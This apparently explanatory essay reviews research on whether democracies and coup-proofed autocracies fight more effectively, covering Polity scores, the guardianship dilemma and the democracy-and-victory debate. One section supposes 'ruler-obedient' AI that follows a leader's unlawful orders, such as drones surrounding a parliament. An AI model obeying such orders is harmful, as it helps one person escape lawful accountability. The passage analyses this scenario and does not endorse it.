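# Military Effectiveness of Accountable and Coup-Proofed Armed Forces, and What Obedient AI Would Change

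## What is being compared: armies, rulers and the fear of coups

Military effectiveness is how well an armed force turns its people and equipment into results in battle and war. Political scientists have argued for decades over whether democracies fight more effectively than autocracies. They have also studied what happens to an army when its ruler organises it to prevent a coup, an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove him. If artificial intelligence takes over much of the work of soldiers and staff officers, somebody will have to decide whose orders it follows, and the evidence on how that choice affects a state's chances in war comes from this research on human armies.

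Suppose two neighbouring states go to war with about the same number of soldiers, tanks and aircraft. In the first, the generals answer to a defence minister, the minister answers to an elected government, parliament votes the money and a court can try an officer who breaks the law. These forces are accountable because their commanders answer to lawful institutions and not to one person. In the second, the president took power by leading a tank column to the palace and fears that another officer could do the same. He therefore keeps his best tanks in a presidential guard near the capital and transfers any general who becomes popular. Which army will get more out of the same equipment, and would the answer be the same if AI did much of the planning and fighting on both sides?

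### Victory and the loss-exchange ratio

*The Effectiveness of Military Organizations* (Millett, Murray and Watman, 1987), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, defines effectiveness as "the process by which armed forces convert resources into fighting power". Resources include money, people, industry, morale and the structure of government. Fighting power is the ability to destroy the enemy while limiting the damage the enemy does in return. By this definition, a huge army can be ineffective and still win because it has so many resources to waste.

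The simplest measure is who won the war. It is easy to collect and is what governments care about, but it fits the definition badly. Counting only victories would rank the Red Army above the Finnish army in the Winter War of 1939–40, which the Soviet Union won. Millett and colleagues thought that ranking plainly wrong, because the Finns got more out of their limited resources in conducting operations. They made the same argument about the Germans, who lost to the Soviet Union in 1945.

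Even the winner of a battle can be hard to identify. Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, list battles in which both sides gained something. In the Tet offensive of 1968, the Vietcong failed to set off the uprising they wanted and were almost destroyed as a fighting force, yet the effect on American politics helped their cause. Egypt's crossing of the Suez Canal in 1973 ended with its Third Army encircled, but President Sadat's standing in the Arab world rose. German troops overran the American defenders of St. Vith in 1944, but only after a delay that gave the Allies time.

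The loss-exchange ratio avoids these judgement calls. It is a side's casualties divided by the casualties it inflicts, so lower is better for that side. An army that loses 2,000 soldiers and inflicts 4,000 casualties scores 0.5, and its opponent scores 2. Biddle and Long always divide the attacker's losses by the defender's, so a high ratio in their tables favours the defender. They also use the logarithm of the ratio, which treats the two sides evenly. The natural logarithm of 0.5 is about −0.69, that of 2 is about +0.69, and that of an even exchange is 0.

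The ratio distinguishes a narrow win from a rout, and it works for fights of very different sizes. A company caught in the open can lose more than half its soldiers in a day, while an army group rarely loses more than a few percent because most of its people are far from the fighting. A casualty rate would make the company look far worse. The ratio mostly avoids this problem because it compares the two sides of the same fight.

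The ratio leaves out some outcomes of a battle, such as the delay that the defenders imposed on the attackers at St. Vith. Biddle and Long report that using other common measures, such as ground gained, did not materially change their results. The ratio by itself also does not separate the effect of skill from that of numbers or better weapons, so researchers have to control for those.

The casualty figures are a bigger worry. Much of the research relies on CDB90, a set of battles that a private firm compiled for the US Army. In 1984, military historians checked 159 entries from eight of its battles and judged 67 percent wrong and another 18 percent questionable. The Army corrected the data in 1986 and 1987, and Biddle and Long fixed more errors. They compared 33 entries with official histories and found that 6 were off by a fifth or more. *Measuring Military Effectiveness* (Cochran and Long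 2017) provides an alternative, with casualty ratios for battles and for whole wars between 1816 and 1990.

### The Polity score

Regime type means where a state stands between democracy and autocracy. Most of the statistical work uses scores from Polity, a data project that rates countries year by year from 1800 onwards. According to the Polity IV Project's *Dataset Users' Manual*, coders award up to ten points for democratic features and up to ten for autocratic ones. They subtract the autocratic total from the democratic one, which gives a score from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy).

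| What the coders look at | Democracy points | Autocracy points |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the chief executive wins office in an election or by selection within the elite | up to 2 | up to 2 |
| How open that office is to newcomers | up to 1 | up to 1 |
| Constraints on the chief executive | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Restrictions on who may take part in politics | none | up to 2 |
| How freely political groups compete | up to 3 | up to 2 |

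Constraints on the executive carry the most weight. A country whose leader goes from unlimited authority to rough parity with a legislature gains seven points from that item alone. This item is also the closest to accountability, and it has several levels. The manual gives the early French Fifth Republic a lower democracy score than the United States or West Germany because President de Gaulle faced fairly light limits. France's score rose under Mitterrand during the first cohabitation, when the president and the government came from opposing camps.

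A more recent case is the United States. The Center for Systemic Peace, which runs Polity, counts countries that score +6 or higher as democracies. It scored the United States at +5 at the end of 2020, at +8 for 2021 and at 0 from 20 January 2025. The Center still codes American elections as competitive, and it gave the zero mainly because it considers presidential authority now unlimited. That is the Center's own judgement, and its downloadable data stop at 2018. But the example shows how a state can keep its elections and still lose much of what makes its forces accountable.

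Two cautions apply to any study that uses the score. First, countries with different mixes of democratic and autocratic features can get the same score in the middle of the scale. The American zero consists of four democracy points minus four autocracy points, but a country with two of each would also get zero, so the manual advises researchers to test the two totals separately. Second, coders disagree. When new teams rescored 148 countries for 1999 and compared the results with the previous year's codes, half matched exactly and about 88 percent fell within two points. The most common disagreement was about constraints on the executive, which matter for measuring accountability.

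### Coup-proofing is a separate variable

None of the items in the table records how officers earn promotion or whether the ruler keeps a second army to watch the first. Both are part of coup-proofing, the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup. This standard definition comes from *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. The actions it covers include giving relatives key posts and counterbalancing, which means splitting armed power among rival forces, such as a presidential guard and the army.

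Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*, uses "coup-proofing" more narrowly, to mean reducing officers' ability to overthrow a ruler, not reducing their wish to do so by paying them well. This narrower sense is more useful for questions about battle, since a generous budget does not by itself make an army fight worse. She also separates coups from civil wars, because coup plotters come from inside the state apparatus, while rebels come from groups that the government has shut out of power.

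Rulers' fear of coups is reasonable. Quinlivan counts 55 attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, about half of them successful. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, three of them in 1949. Hafez al-Asad, who took power in the coup of November 1970, was still in power when Quinlivan wrote, as was Saddam Hussein in Iraq.

Autocrats differ in how much they fear their officers, and so in how much they coup-proof their armies. Sudduth cites Stephen Biddle and Robert Zirkle's comparison of two autocracies at war. Saddam Hussein, who saw a high risk of a coup, purged and rotated his commanders, while the leaders of North Vietnam saw little risk and relaxed their political controls over the army. Talmadge (2015), in *The Dictator's Army*, argues that a dictatorship with ambitions abroad and no serious coup threat can adopt practices usually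 associated with democracies. The threat can also change over time within one regime, and the practices can differ from one unit to the next. An army can therefore change a great deal while its country's Polity score stays the same.

Some researchers measure regime type separately from relations between government and army. Biddle and Long use the Polity democracy score for regime type and a count of coups in the five years before the war for relations with the army. But a ruler who coup-proofs well has no coups, so the count makes his relations with the army look harmonious. Vipin Narang and Talmadge instead asked thirteen questions about each country. Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* lists six of them, none about elections. They include whether an intelligence service exists to watch the regular military and whether civilian leaders and officers have a regular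 forum for exchanging information.

### The guardianship dilemma

The usual explanation for why a ruler would risk weakening his own army is the guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect him is also strong enough to overthrow him. Machiavelli made the same complaint about mercenary captains, who were either too able to trust or too incompetent to be useful. *Right or Wrong?* (Feaver 2025) treats a version of the problem as the central concern of the theory of civil–military relations, which covers democracies too.

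In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue that a ruler can build the army he needs and risk a coup, or keep it weak and stay exposed to his other enemies. The extreme form of the second option is to have no army at all, as in Costa Rica. Most rulers look for something in between.

McMahon and Slantchev argue that the usual statement of the dilemma is flawed because a general who seizes power inherits the ruler's enemies. In their model, a general with competence θ and resources m beats an opponent with resources n with probability θm / (θm + n). The ruler's defences have size 1 and the outside enemy has size T. A loyal general who beats the enemy keeps a benefit b, between 0 and 1. A general who attempts a coup loses c, and gets the full prize of 1 only if he beats the ruler's defences and then the enemy.

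Suppose, with made-up numbers, that θ = 1, m = 2, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, so the general beats the palace guard two times in three. If the enemy is weak (T = 0.5), his army wins 80 percent of the time. Loyalty is then worth 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to him and a coup about 0.67 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.43, so he attempts a coup. If the enemy is strong (T = 8), the same army wins only 20 percent of the time. Loyalty is then worth 0.06 and a coup about 0.03, so he stays loyal. The model assumes that a coup leaves the army at full strength against the enemy, which makes a coup look more attractive than it would be.

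So a ruler who knew the size of the threat could arm his general against a serious enemy without much fear. But the general, as a professional soldier, often knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who guesses that the threat is small keeps his army small and loyal, and it is badly unprepared if he is wrong. A ruler who guesses that the threat is large still holds the army back somewhat out of fear, yet gives it enough to make a coup attractive if the enemy turns out to be weak. McMahon and Slantchev therefore attribute the danger to this gap in knowledge, not to the external threat itself.

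Soldiers can also betray a ruler by declining to defend him against a popular uprising or a rebellion, a second option that *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) adds to the theory.

### Ruler-obedient and institution-deferring AI

Ruler-obedient AI carries out one individual's orders whether or not they are lawful. Institution-deferring AI carries out only orders given under lawful authority and refuses others, even from the head of state. The two would behave alike for most of a war, since an order to hold a bridge is normally lawful. They would differ if a president who had lost an election ordered armed drones to surround the parliament. Both are pure types, and a real arsenal could contain some of each. A country's regime type also need not determine which type of AI it has. An elected leader could acquire ruler-obedient systems, and the country's Polity score might not change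 for years.

Research on human armies is relevant to these machines because rulers coup-proof their forces only when soldiers can disobey. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the outcome depends on a general who compares two payoffs and picks one. Ruler-obedient AI, if it worked as intended, would make no such comparison, so a ruler who commanded enough of it would have less reason to keep rival forces or sideline able officers. How much this would help him in war depends on how much those practices weaken armies, which the historical record can help estimate. Institution-deferring AI would still refuse unlawful orders but is supposed never to seize power. Its closest human counterpart is the accountable army, but part of the case for such armies rests on their members' morale and initiative, and that part may not carry over to machines.

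## Do democracies win more of their wars?

This debate began with victory, although victory is a crude measure of how well an army fights. For a long time most writers expected democracies to do badly in war. *Democracy and Victory* (Desch 2002) traces that view from Thucydides, who chronicled Sparta's defeat of democratic Athens, to Tocqueville and to twentieth-century writers such as George Kennan. John F. Kennedy also thought that a democracy was at a disadvantage against a state built mainly for war. When political scientists began to count wars systematically in the 1990s, they found that democracies won more often than other states.

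### The record since 1815

Lake's *Powerful Pacifists* (1992) found that democracies were more likely than autocracies to win when the two fought. He used the Correlates of War data set, which records who fought in each war since 1815, who started it, who won and how strong each country was. He classed states as democracies using the usual Polity cut-off of 6. In a review of the debate, *Demokratien und militärische Effektivität*, Minkwitz (2005) reports that on Lake's figures democracies won about four wars for every one they lost.

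Lake's explanation was economic. Rulers can use the state's power to take more from society than its services are worth, which economists call rent seeking. He argued that this is hardest in democracies, where society can control the state more easily. In his account, autocracies therefore have more to gain from expansion and start more wars. Democracies grow richer, so they have more resources for fighting.

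*Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory* (Reiter and Stam 1998) compares two kinds of explanation. If democracies fight more effectively, they should win more often whether they attack or defend. If their leaders are only more careful about starting wars, the advantage should appear mainly in the wars they start. *Democracies at War* (Reiter and Stam 2002) reports that democracies had won more than three quarters of their wars since 1815. According to Minkwitz, the book shows that democracies won 93 percent of the wars they started and 63 percent of those started against them.

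Their statistical analysis covers 197 cases, each one state in one war. They left out 17 wars on the Correlates of War list, including Korea and the Gulf War of 1990–91, and split some others, such as the two world wars, into phases. Their models control for a state's power, its allies' power, the quality of its troops, terrain, and strategy.

Desch re-ran one of these models on their data. Each point on the Polity scale had a coefficient of 0.068 for states that started a war and 0.064 for their targets, both statistically significant. With power and strategy controlled for, democracy is therefore associated with victory about equally for attackers and defenders. This looks more like the result of better fighting than of careful choice of wars, but if democratic leaders won by picking weak enemies, that effect would appear in the power variables instead of the democracy coefficient.

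Reiter and Stam credited democracies' victories to cautious leaders and better soldiers. They rejected several popular explanations, finding that democracies did not owe their victories to being generally richer, drawing more soldiers and money from their societies, or getting help from other democracies out of fellow feeling.

### Desch's recount

Desch first repeated the counts with newer versions of the data. By Lake's method, there were 31 wars involving a democracy. Three were draws, and democracies won 23 of the other 28. By Reiter and Stam's method, which compares the democracy scores of the two sides, 51 wars had a usable result, and the more democratic side won 36 of them.

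He then argued that most of these wars are unfair tests. Some data sets lump separate wars together. In a "mixed alliance" the democracies supplied less than half their side's strength on at least two of three measures: iron and steel production, troops and population. In a "gross mismatch" one side had more than twice the other's strength on two of the three. In other wars one side had far more at stake. He also changed codings he considered wrong, such as those that counted the War of Attrition of 1969–70 and the 1982 war in Lebanon as Israeli victories. Most analysts regard both as draws.

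The Second World War illustrates his point. Counted as one war, it is a victory for the democracies. But in 1940 Germany beat Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands with about 0.8 times their steel production and population and 0.9 times their troops. For most of the war, about 85 percent of the German army was on the eastern front, so the Soviet Union was mainly responsible for defeating it. In the Pacific the Allies had 13 times Japan's steel production and 10 times its population, which is enough to explain their victory without a theory of democracy.

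| Wars counted by Desch | Won by the democracy or more democratic side | Lost | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decided wars with a clear democracy | 23 | 5 | 82% |
| All decided wars between sides with different scores | 36 | 15 | 71% |
| "Fair fights" with a clear democracy | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| All "fair fights" | 12 | 9 | 57% |

The last two rows depend on many judgements. One of the three defeats is the First World War up to 1917, a war the democracies went on to win. Three of the six victories are Israel's. The 21 fair fights also include wars in which neither side was a democracy, so Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 and its conquest of Manchuria in the 1930s count as wins for the more democratic side. The wars that Desch names in his footnotes total 13 wins and 8 defeats, not the 12 and 9 in his text.

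His filter still makes sense for studying military effectiveness. If a democracy wins because it attacked a much weaker country or because the Red Army was on its side, the victory is weak evidence of how well its own forces used their resources. But the filter leaves only 21 wars. If the two sides' chances had been even, the more democratic one would still have won at least 12 of them about a third of the time. If its true chance had been 71 percent, as in the full list, it would have won 12 or fewer about 13 percent of the time. Neither result would be surprising, so the 12–9 record is not enough to tell whether the true chance was 50 or 71 percent.

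### The regression behind the recount

Desch also ran the comparison as a probit regression, which gives the probability of winning as Φ(a + b × Polity score). The function Φ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50 percent. The coefficient b measures how strongly democracy is related to winning, and its standard error measures how much the estimate could vary by chance. He ran the model without control variables, first on Reiter and Stam's 197 cases and then on the 34 that remained after his corrections.

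| | All cases | Fair fights only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 197 | 34 |
| Coefficient on democracy | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Standard error | 0.014 | 0.031 |
| Chance of winning at Polity +10 | 69% | 51% |
| Chance of winning at Polity −10 | 41% | 24% |

The chances of winning in the last two rows follow from his coefficients. They are lower for the fair fights because that set contains relatively fewer winners, but the gap between a full democracy and a full autocracy is nearly the same, at about 28 percentage points in the full set and 27 in the fair fights.

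Desch correctly reported that the democracy variable was no longer significant in the reduced set. But significance depends on the size of the coefficient relative to its standard error, and only the standard error changed. It grew by a factor of 2.3. Cutting the sample from 197 cases to 34 should by itself increase it by a factor of about 2.4, so the loss of cases accounts for the whole change.

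The reduced test is therefore too weak to show that the effect vanished. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.025, a slight disadvantage for democracies, to about 0.098, nearly three times the original estimate. If the effect were the same size as in the full set, a test with this standard error would find it significant only about one time in five. Desch could fairly say that the fair fights alone do not establish a democratic advantage, but they do not refute one either. He also ran the larger model on the fair fights and found no sign that democracies choose their wars better. That result carries even less weight, because the model has a dozen variables and there are so few cases.

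His claim that democracy has one of the smallest effects of any variable has a similar problem. He compared how much the probability of winning changes per unit of each variable, which was 0.027 for democracy among states that start wars and 1.475 for military power, but the variables are measured in different units. A probability cannot rise by more than 1, so 1.475 cannot be the effect of a full-unit increase in power, which must vary by small fractions of a unit. By the same calculation, a ten-point increase on the Polity scale would raise the probability of winning by roughly 27 percentage points, which is not small.

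Desch's claim that regime type predicts little by itself is better supported. A model that includes only democracy fits about 2 percent better than a guess that gives every state the same chance of winning. The full model, which includes power, terrain and strategy, fits 52 percent better.

### Britain, Israel and the United States

A better objection is that a few countries account for many of the cases. The 197 cases involve only 66 countries. Among the most democratic states, those with scores of 9 or 10, Britain, Israel and the United States supply about 56 percent of the cases and 75 percent of the victories.

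These two figures imply that the other full democracies won only about two fifths as often as the big three. Part of the reason is probably that Reiter and Stam count Germany's victories over Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and France separately, and Denmark would have lost under any form of government. Even so, the democratic advantage at the top of the scale depends largely on three countries. Each may have had its own reasons for winning, since one is an island with a large navy, one a small state fighting for survival, and one a continental power between two oceans. Standard tests also assume that cases are independent, which is hard to believe when the same country appears in war after war. If they are not, even the standard error for the full set is too small.

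Desch also argues that democracy and victory may have common causes. Wealth, education, strong institutions, secure borders, good allies and weak neighbours all help a country both to become a democracy and to win wars. In that case, a country should have won about as often before it became a democracy as afterwards. He tested this on Britain and France, which both have long histories before democracy. Britain won 35 of about 43 wars after 1648 (81 percent) and 8 of 9 in the modern Correlates of War data (89 percent). France won 18 of 31 (58 percent) and 9 of 16 (56 percent). Each country's rate differs little between the two sets, while the difference between the countries is large.

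The comparison supports him, but two countries are a weak test, and Britain's record has another possible explanation. Its parliament has controlled the army's funding since the late seventeenth century, long before most Britons could vote. This early accountability would explain the record as well as the Channel does.

Desch also pointed out that the average winner was not a democracy. The mean democracy score of winners was 0.59 in Lake's data and −1.41 in Reiter and Stam's. These averages mean little unless one also knows who fought, and most of the states that fought wars since 1815 were not democracies. Reiter and Stam found that the most democratic and the most autocratic states tend to win, while those in the middle tend to lose. Desch suggested that settled regimes of either kind fight better than regimes in transition. If he is right, how firmly a government is established may matter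 more than how accountable it is.

### The replies

*International Security* published three replies to Desch together with his answer, "Democracy and Victory: Fair Fights or Food Fights?" (Desch 2003). Reiter and Stam argued that cutting so many cases had skewed his results. The regression supports only part of this complaint. The cut did not bias the estimate, which stayed the same, but made it far less certain.

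David Lake objected to the whole design. His theory is about probabilities, so an occasional democratic defeat or lopsided victory does not count against it. It also holds that democracies win partly because they are richer and because other democracies join them against a dictatorship, so removing the mismatches and many of the alliances removes part of the effect he wanted to measure. This is a fair answer to the question of who wins wars, but it does not help much in judging who fights better with the same resources.

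Ajin Choi gave two reasons to think that democracies make better allies. First, a democratic leader who wants to abandon an ally needs the consent of veto players, such as a parliament. Second, democratic politics is transparent, so allies can see what their partner is likely to do.

Reiter (2010) continued the argument about what counts as a victory in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, defending the usual practice of asking which side better achieved its military goals by the end of the war. Critics call Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign a draw because Israel had to give the territory back, which makes long-term benefits the standard. Reiter replied that this standard would also disqualify many autocratic victories, such as Germany's over Poland and France or Iraq's over Kuwait in 1990. He is right that a stricter standard has to apply to both sides,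 but this does not answer the complaint about the War of Attrition and Lebanon, which are also coded as draws in the original data. The essay also addresses Alexander Downes's criticism of the theory, which concerns how leaders choose wars.

### How much is due to allies

The 2003 debate left open how much of the advantage comes from allies. In *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict*, Graham, Gartzke and Fariss (2015) studied all wars from 1816 to 2000 and, separately, all militarized disputes, which include shows of force short of war. They conclude that democracies fight with more and stronger partners, and that coalition size accounts for most of the direct effect of regime type on victory, or all of it in some versions of the analysis. They suggest that democracies have more partners because their war aims may be easier to share among the victors, so an extra partner does not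 dilute the spoils.

Estimates in *Regime Type, Coalition Size, and Victory*, an appendix by Graham, Gartzke and Fariss, imply that a state with a Polity score of +10 had about twice as many partners in wars as an equally powerful state with a score of −10, and about three times as many in the larger sample of disputes. When they estimated coalitions and victory together, the coefficient linking democracy directly to victory fell almost to zero (0.0001 for wars and −0.001 for disputes), while the coefficient for partners remained positive and significant.

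Their example is the Korean War. By their count, 16 of the 22 members of the American-led coalition were democracies, and only two non-democracies from outside the region, Colombia and Ethiopia, sent forces. Many members sent few troops, so taking part required little, yet few autocracies joined. The example illustrates the size of democratic coalitions better than their success, because the war ended in a draw.

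It also matters whether democracies attract allies in general or mainly each other. Desch noted that purely democratic alliances made up only 3 percent of all alliances between 1920 and 1939 and 11 percent between 1946 and 1965, but those shares are bound to be low when few countries are democracies. Graham and colleagues instead looked at each pair of states in each year and found that two democracies were allied 9.4 percent of the time, two autocracies 7.7 percent, and a democracy and an autocracy only 3 percent. States with similar governments were more likely to ally, and these figures don't suggest that states in general prefer democratic partners.

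Some results in the appendix also fit the theory less well. On a revised list of wars that Reiter, Stam and Michael Horowitz published in 2014, the coefficient on democracy (0.041) remained significant even after Graham and colleagues controlled for the number of partners. When they estimated coalitions and victory jointly on that list, the number of partners had no effect on winning, although the partners' combined strength did. In the original data, controlling for who started the war weakened the effect of the number of partners on victory in wars, and in several versions the effect lost significance.

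In a model that let the effect of democracy on coalition size differ between periods and controlled for the share of democracies in the world, a higher Polity score was associated with having more wartime partners only after 1945. A cruder yes-or-no measure of democracy still showed a weak link in earlier years. Large democratic coalitions may therefore be mostly a product of the Cold War and the years since, as Desch suspected of democratic alliances generally.

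Allies clearly help, and democracies have had more of them, at least since 1945, but the share of democracies' advantage that allies explain depends on which wars are counted. Like Reiter and Stam, Graham and colleagues find in their models that any direct advantage of democracy is larger when the democracy started the war. The part of democracies' record that comes from coalitions is not evidence of the quality of their own armies. Allies may still matter a great deal to a state planning for war, because an extra division from an ally is as useful as one of its own.

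### Long wars and insurgencies

Most of the evidence so far concerns wars between states, and many of the victories came quickly. Reiter and Stam argue that public support for a war erodes as casualties mount, so democratic leaders either fight short wars or settle for less than victory. *The Declining Advantages of Democracy*, a 1998 article by Scott Bennett and Allan Stam, models the outcome and length of wars together and indicates that a democracy's edge does not last indefinitely. Reiter cites their work for the finding that democracies fight significantly shorter wars, and cites a 2004 study by Branislav Slantchev for the claim that democracies win because they start short wars.

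Win rates such as 23 out of 28 leave out draws, the result a democracy would get by settling early. Counting the three draws, democracies won 23 of 31 wars, or 74 percent. Desch's draws are Korea, the War of Attrition and Lebanon. The United States or Israel fought each of them after 1945, and those two countries also account for many of the victories.

It is harder to say why the advantage shrinks as wars go on. Voters may lose patience, or autocracies may be better at forcing people to keep fighting. Or a democracy's wars may become long mainly when its leaders misjudged the enemy at the start, in which case length would be a sign of a bad choice rather than a cause of failure. Whatever the reason, a government that expects a long war of attrition should not rely on a win rate that comes largely from short wars.

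Minkwitz notes that the debate over democratic victory deals only with wars between states, not with conflicts inside them, such as insurgencies. Desch uses Israel to illustrate the difference. It did well in the conventional wars of 1948 and 1967, when its survival was at stake, and badly in Lebanon after 1982 and against the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987. Desch attributes this to the stakes. The historian Martin van Creveld, whom he quotes, focuses more on the army itself. Israeli forces had won short wars through initiative and aggressiveness, which worked against them in a long conflict that required patience and restraint. Initiative is also among the qualities that Reiter and Stam credit to democratic soldiers, so a habit that helps them win conventional battles may hurt them when they police an uprising.

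Gil Merom's *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* covers France in Algeria, Israel in Lebanon and the United States in Vietnam. Democracies failed in all three, so the book can explain how they lose such wars but cannot show that autocracies win them more often.

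## How accountability affects the choice of wars and the advice leaders hear

A democracy with an ordinary army could win most of its wars if its leaders stayed out of those they were likely to lose. Political scientists call this the selection effect, and it is the "cautious leaders" half of Reiter and Stam's explanation for democratic victories.

Reiter gives two explanations for it, the first of which is punishment. An elected leader who starts a war and loses it is likely to lose office, so she attacks only when she is very confident of winning. An autocrat can put down the protests that follow a defeat, so starting a risky war is less dangerous for him.

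Accountability also affects the information leaders receive. A leader who wants to avoid losing a war depends on other people to tell her which wars she is likely to lose. In a democracy, the press and the opposition can find the flaws in a war plan. Officers usually owe their rank to merit and don't risk prison for telling the leader that an attack would fail. In a dictatorship that promotes officers for loyalty, a general who doubts the plan has good reason to keep quiet, so the ruler overestimates his chances of winning.

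### An example with numbers

Suppose a leader starts a war if

pW − (1 − p)L − c > 0

where p is the chance of victory, W the value of winning, L the leader's personal loss from defeat and c the cost of fighting. This means that the leader attacks when p is above (L + c) / (W + L). Let W = 1 and c = 0.1. For a leader whom defeat would ruin (L = 3), the threshold is 3.1 / 4 = 0.775. For one who would barely suffer (L = 0.2), it is 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25.

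Now suppose the chances of victory in the available wars are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The cautious leader fights only the wars with a chance above 0.775 and wins about 89 percent of them. The careless leader fights every war with a chance above 0.25 and wins about 63 percent, although their armies are equally good.

If flatterers add 0.3 to every estimate of the chance of winning, the cautious leader still waits for an estimate of 0.775, but she now attacks when the true chance is as low as 0.475. The careless leader attacks at every opportunity.

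| | Cautious leader, honest advice | Cautious leader, flattered | Careless leader, honest advice | Careless leader, flattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest true chance at which the leader attacks | 0.775 | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Share of available wars started | 22.5% | 52.5% | 75% | 100% |
| Share of those wars won | 89% | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| Leader's average gain per available war | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

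Honest advice is worth far more to the leader who fears defeat. If she listens to flatterers, she loses on average and would do better never to fight. The careless leader loses very little by listening to flatterers, so he has little reason to protect officers who bring bad news. (His gain leaves out the harm a lost war does to the country.) In this example, the threat of punishment also gives a leader a reason to want good information.

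### Do defeated leaders lose office?

The example assumes that defeat harms accountable leaders more than unaccountable ones. Some well-known cases fit this assumption. Golda Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, resigned over Israel's errors in the 1973 war, and Lyndon Johnson dropped his bid for re-election in 1968 as the war in Vietnam went badly. By contrast, Egypt's President Nasser stayed in power after the defeats of 1956 and 1967.

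The systematic evidence is less clear. Reiter cites a 2008 article by Hein Goemans, which found that elected leaders who lose wars are significantly more likely to lose office by extralegal means, and so to face death, prison or exile. Alexander Downes, a critic of the selection effect, disputed this use of the article in a written debate, *Exchange on Democracy and Victory* (Ball, Reiter and colleagues 2011), pointing out that the theory depends on regular removal, by election or impeachment, and that the article found no increase in such removals after a defeat. An earlier article by Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans also found that neither victory nor defeat had a systematic effect on whether democratic leaders lost office.

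Downes's objection is serious. A leader's calculation does not depend on who would remove her from office, but if elections do not punish defeat, accountable institutions may not be what makes elected leaders careful.

L depends on how bad it is to lose office as well as how likely. Suppose that defeat gives an elected leader a 50 percent chance of a retirement that she counts as a loss of 2, and gives a dictator a 10 percent chance of an execution that he counts as a loss of 20. Then L is 1 for her and 2 for him. With the same W and c as before, she attacks when the chance of victory is above 0.55, and he attacks only when it is above 0.70. The numbers are invented, but they show that a dictator who would probably survive a defeat could still be more careful than an elected leader.

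### Downes counts the draws

Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, reanalysed Reiter and Stam's data with two changes. He included draws alongside victories and defeats, where Reiter and Stam had analysed them separately, because a leader who fears the voters should also avoid a bloody stalemate. He also added a category for states that joined a war already under way, which Reiter and Stam had classed as either initiators or targets. A joiner can see how a war is going before committing itself, so its record is evidence about a different kind of decision.

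With these changes, democracies were still somewhat more likely to win than autocracies in all three categories, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Including draws mattered most, since that alone removed the significance for initiators and targets. The democratic advantage lost significance in Desch's fair fights because he dropped cases, whereas including draws adds cases to the test, so this result is harder to dismiss.

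Reiter and Stam replied in *Another Skirmish in the Battle over Democracies and War* (Reiter, Stam and Downes 2009). According to Downes's later summary, they objected that he had put all non-democracies into one group, but did not dispute his results directly. Their theory distinguishes autocracies from oligarchies, their name for the states between autocracy and democracy. They fitted fractional polynomials, which allow a curved relationship between the democracy score and victory, and found that democracies did best, oligarchies did worst and autocracies came in between.

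Downes replied that Reiter and Stam had used the same two-way division in their own book. He also argued that their test for a curve showed only that the curved terms were significant, when they should have checked whether the curved model explained the outcomes better than a straight line. The two models explained the outcomes equally well, even on Reiter and Stam's original data, and he found no sign of a curve with the draws and joiners included either. Without a better fit there is no reason to believe in the curve, so his rejoinder also casts doubt on their finding that very autocratic states win more often than those in the middle. The remaining democratic advantage is small and could be due to chance.

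### Why Johnson fought in Vietnam

Downes's main case study is the American war in Vietnam, one of the draws that Reiter and Stam's main analysis left out. The 1973 settlement preserved South Vietnam but let roughly 200,000 North Vietnamese soldiers stay there. Downes codes the United States as the initiator because it was the first state to use force against the other, when it bombed North Vietnam in February 1965.

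Reiter objects that American leaders saw the bombing as a response to a Viet Cong attack on their forces at Pleiku. But Johnson had already chosen sustained bombing on 1 December 1964. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that "Pleikus are streetcars", meaning that Washington had been waiting for such an incident.

Johnson's advisers expected a long and costly stalemate. In a memorandum of 20 July 1965, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara proposed raising the force to 175,000 troops by the end of the year and adding another 100,000 in 1966. He admitted that the Viet Cong might go back to a protracted war, but concluded that the plan offered "a good chance of achieving an acceptable outcome".

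According to Downes, Johnson went ahead in Vietnam partly because he believed that pulling out would cause a backlash and destroy the Great Society, his programme of domestic reform. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices* also traces his decisions there to his passion for domestic policy. According to *The War Bells Have Rung*, he kept the July 1965 troop decision as quiet as he could to protect his reforms, an approach that "all but assured a bloody stalemate".

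If this is right, accountability helped push Johnson into the war. If a leader expects a penalty B for staying out, the threshold becomes (L + c − B) / (W + L). With L = 3 and B = 2, it falls from 0.775 to 0.275, almost as low as the careless leader's 0.25. A leader who answers to voters can therefore be as reckless as one who answers to nobody, if she expects the voters to punish her for keeping the peace.

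Johnson may also have overestimated the penalty. A 1965 memorandum, reproduced on the history website Not Even Past, argued that his administration was in a stronger position to cut its losses than any other that century, and called 1965 "the year of minimum political risk".

Reiter accepts that the chances of victory were only moderate but argues that most of the case still fits the theory, because the decision was popular and the public thought the stakes were high enough to justify a doubtful war. In a September 1964 poll, 45 percent of Americans wanted to keep supporting South Vietnam, 36 percent wanted to attack the North and 19 percent wanted to withdraw.

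Downes replies that this poll came soon after a reported naval clash in the Gulf of Tonkin had stirred up the public. In April 1964, only slightly more than a third of Americans said they paid attention to events in Vietnam. He rightly rejects the polls taken after the bombing began, because people tend to rally behind a president once a war starts. Approval of Johnson's handling of Vietnam rose from 41 to 60 percent after the first air strikes of February 1965. In the September poll, few Americans wanted to leave Vietnam, but most did not want to attack the North. Johnson seems to have had a good deal of freedom to choose.

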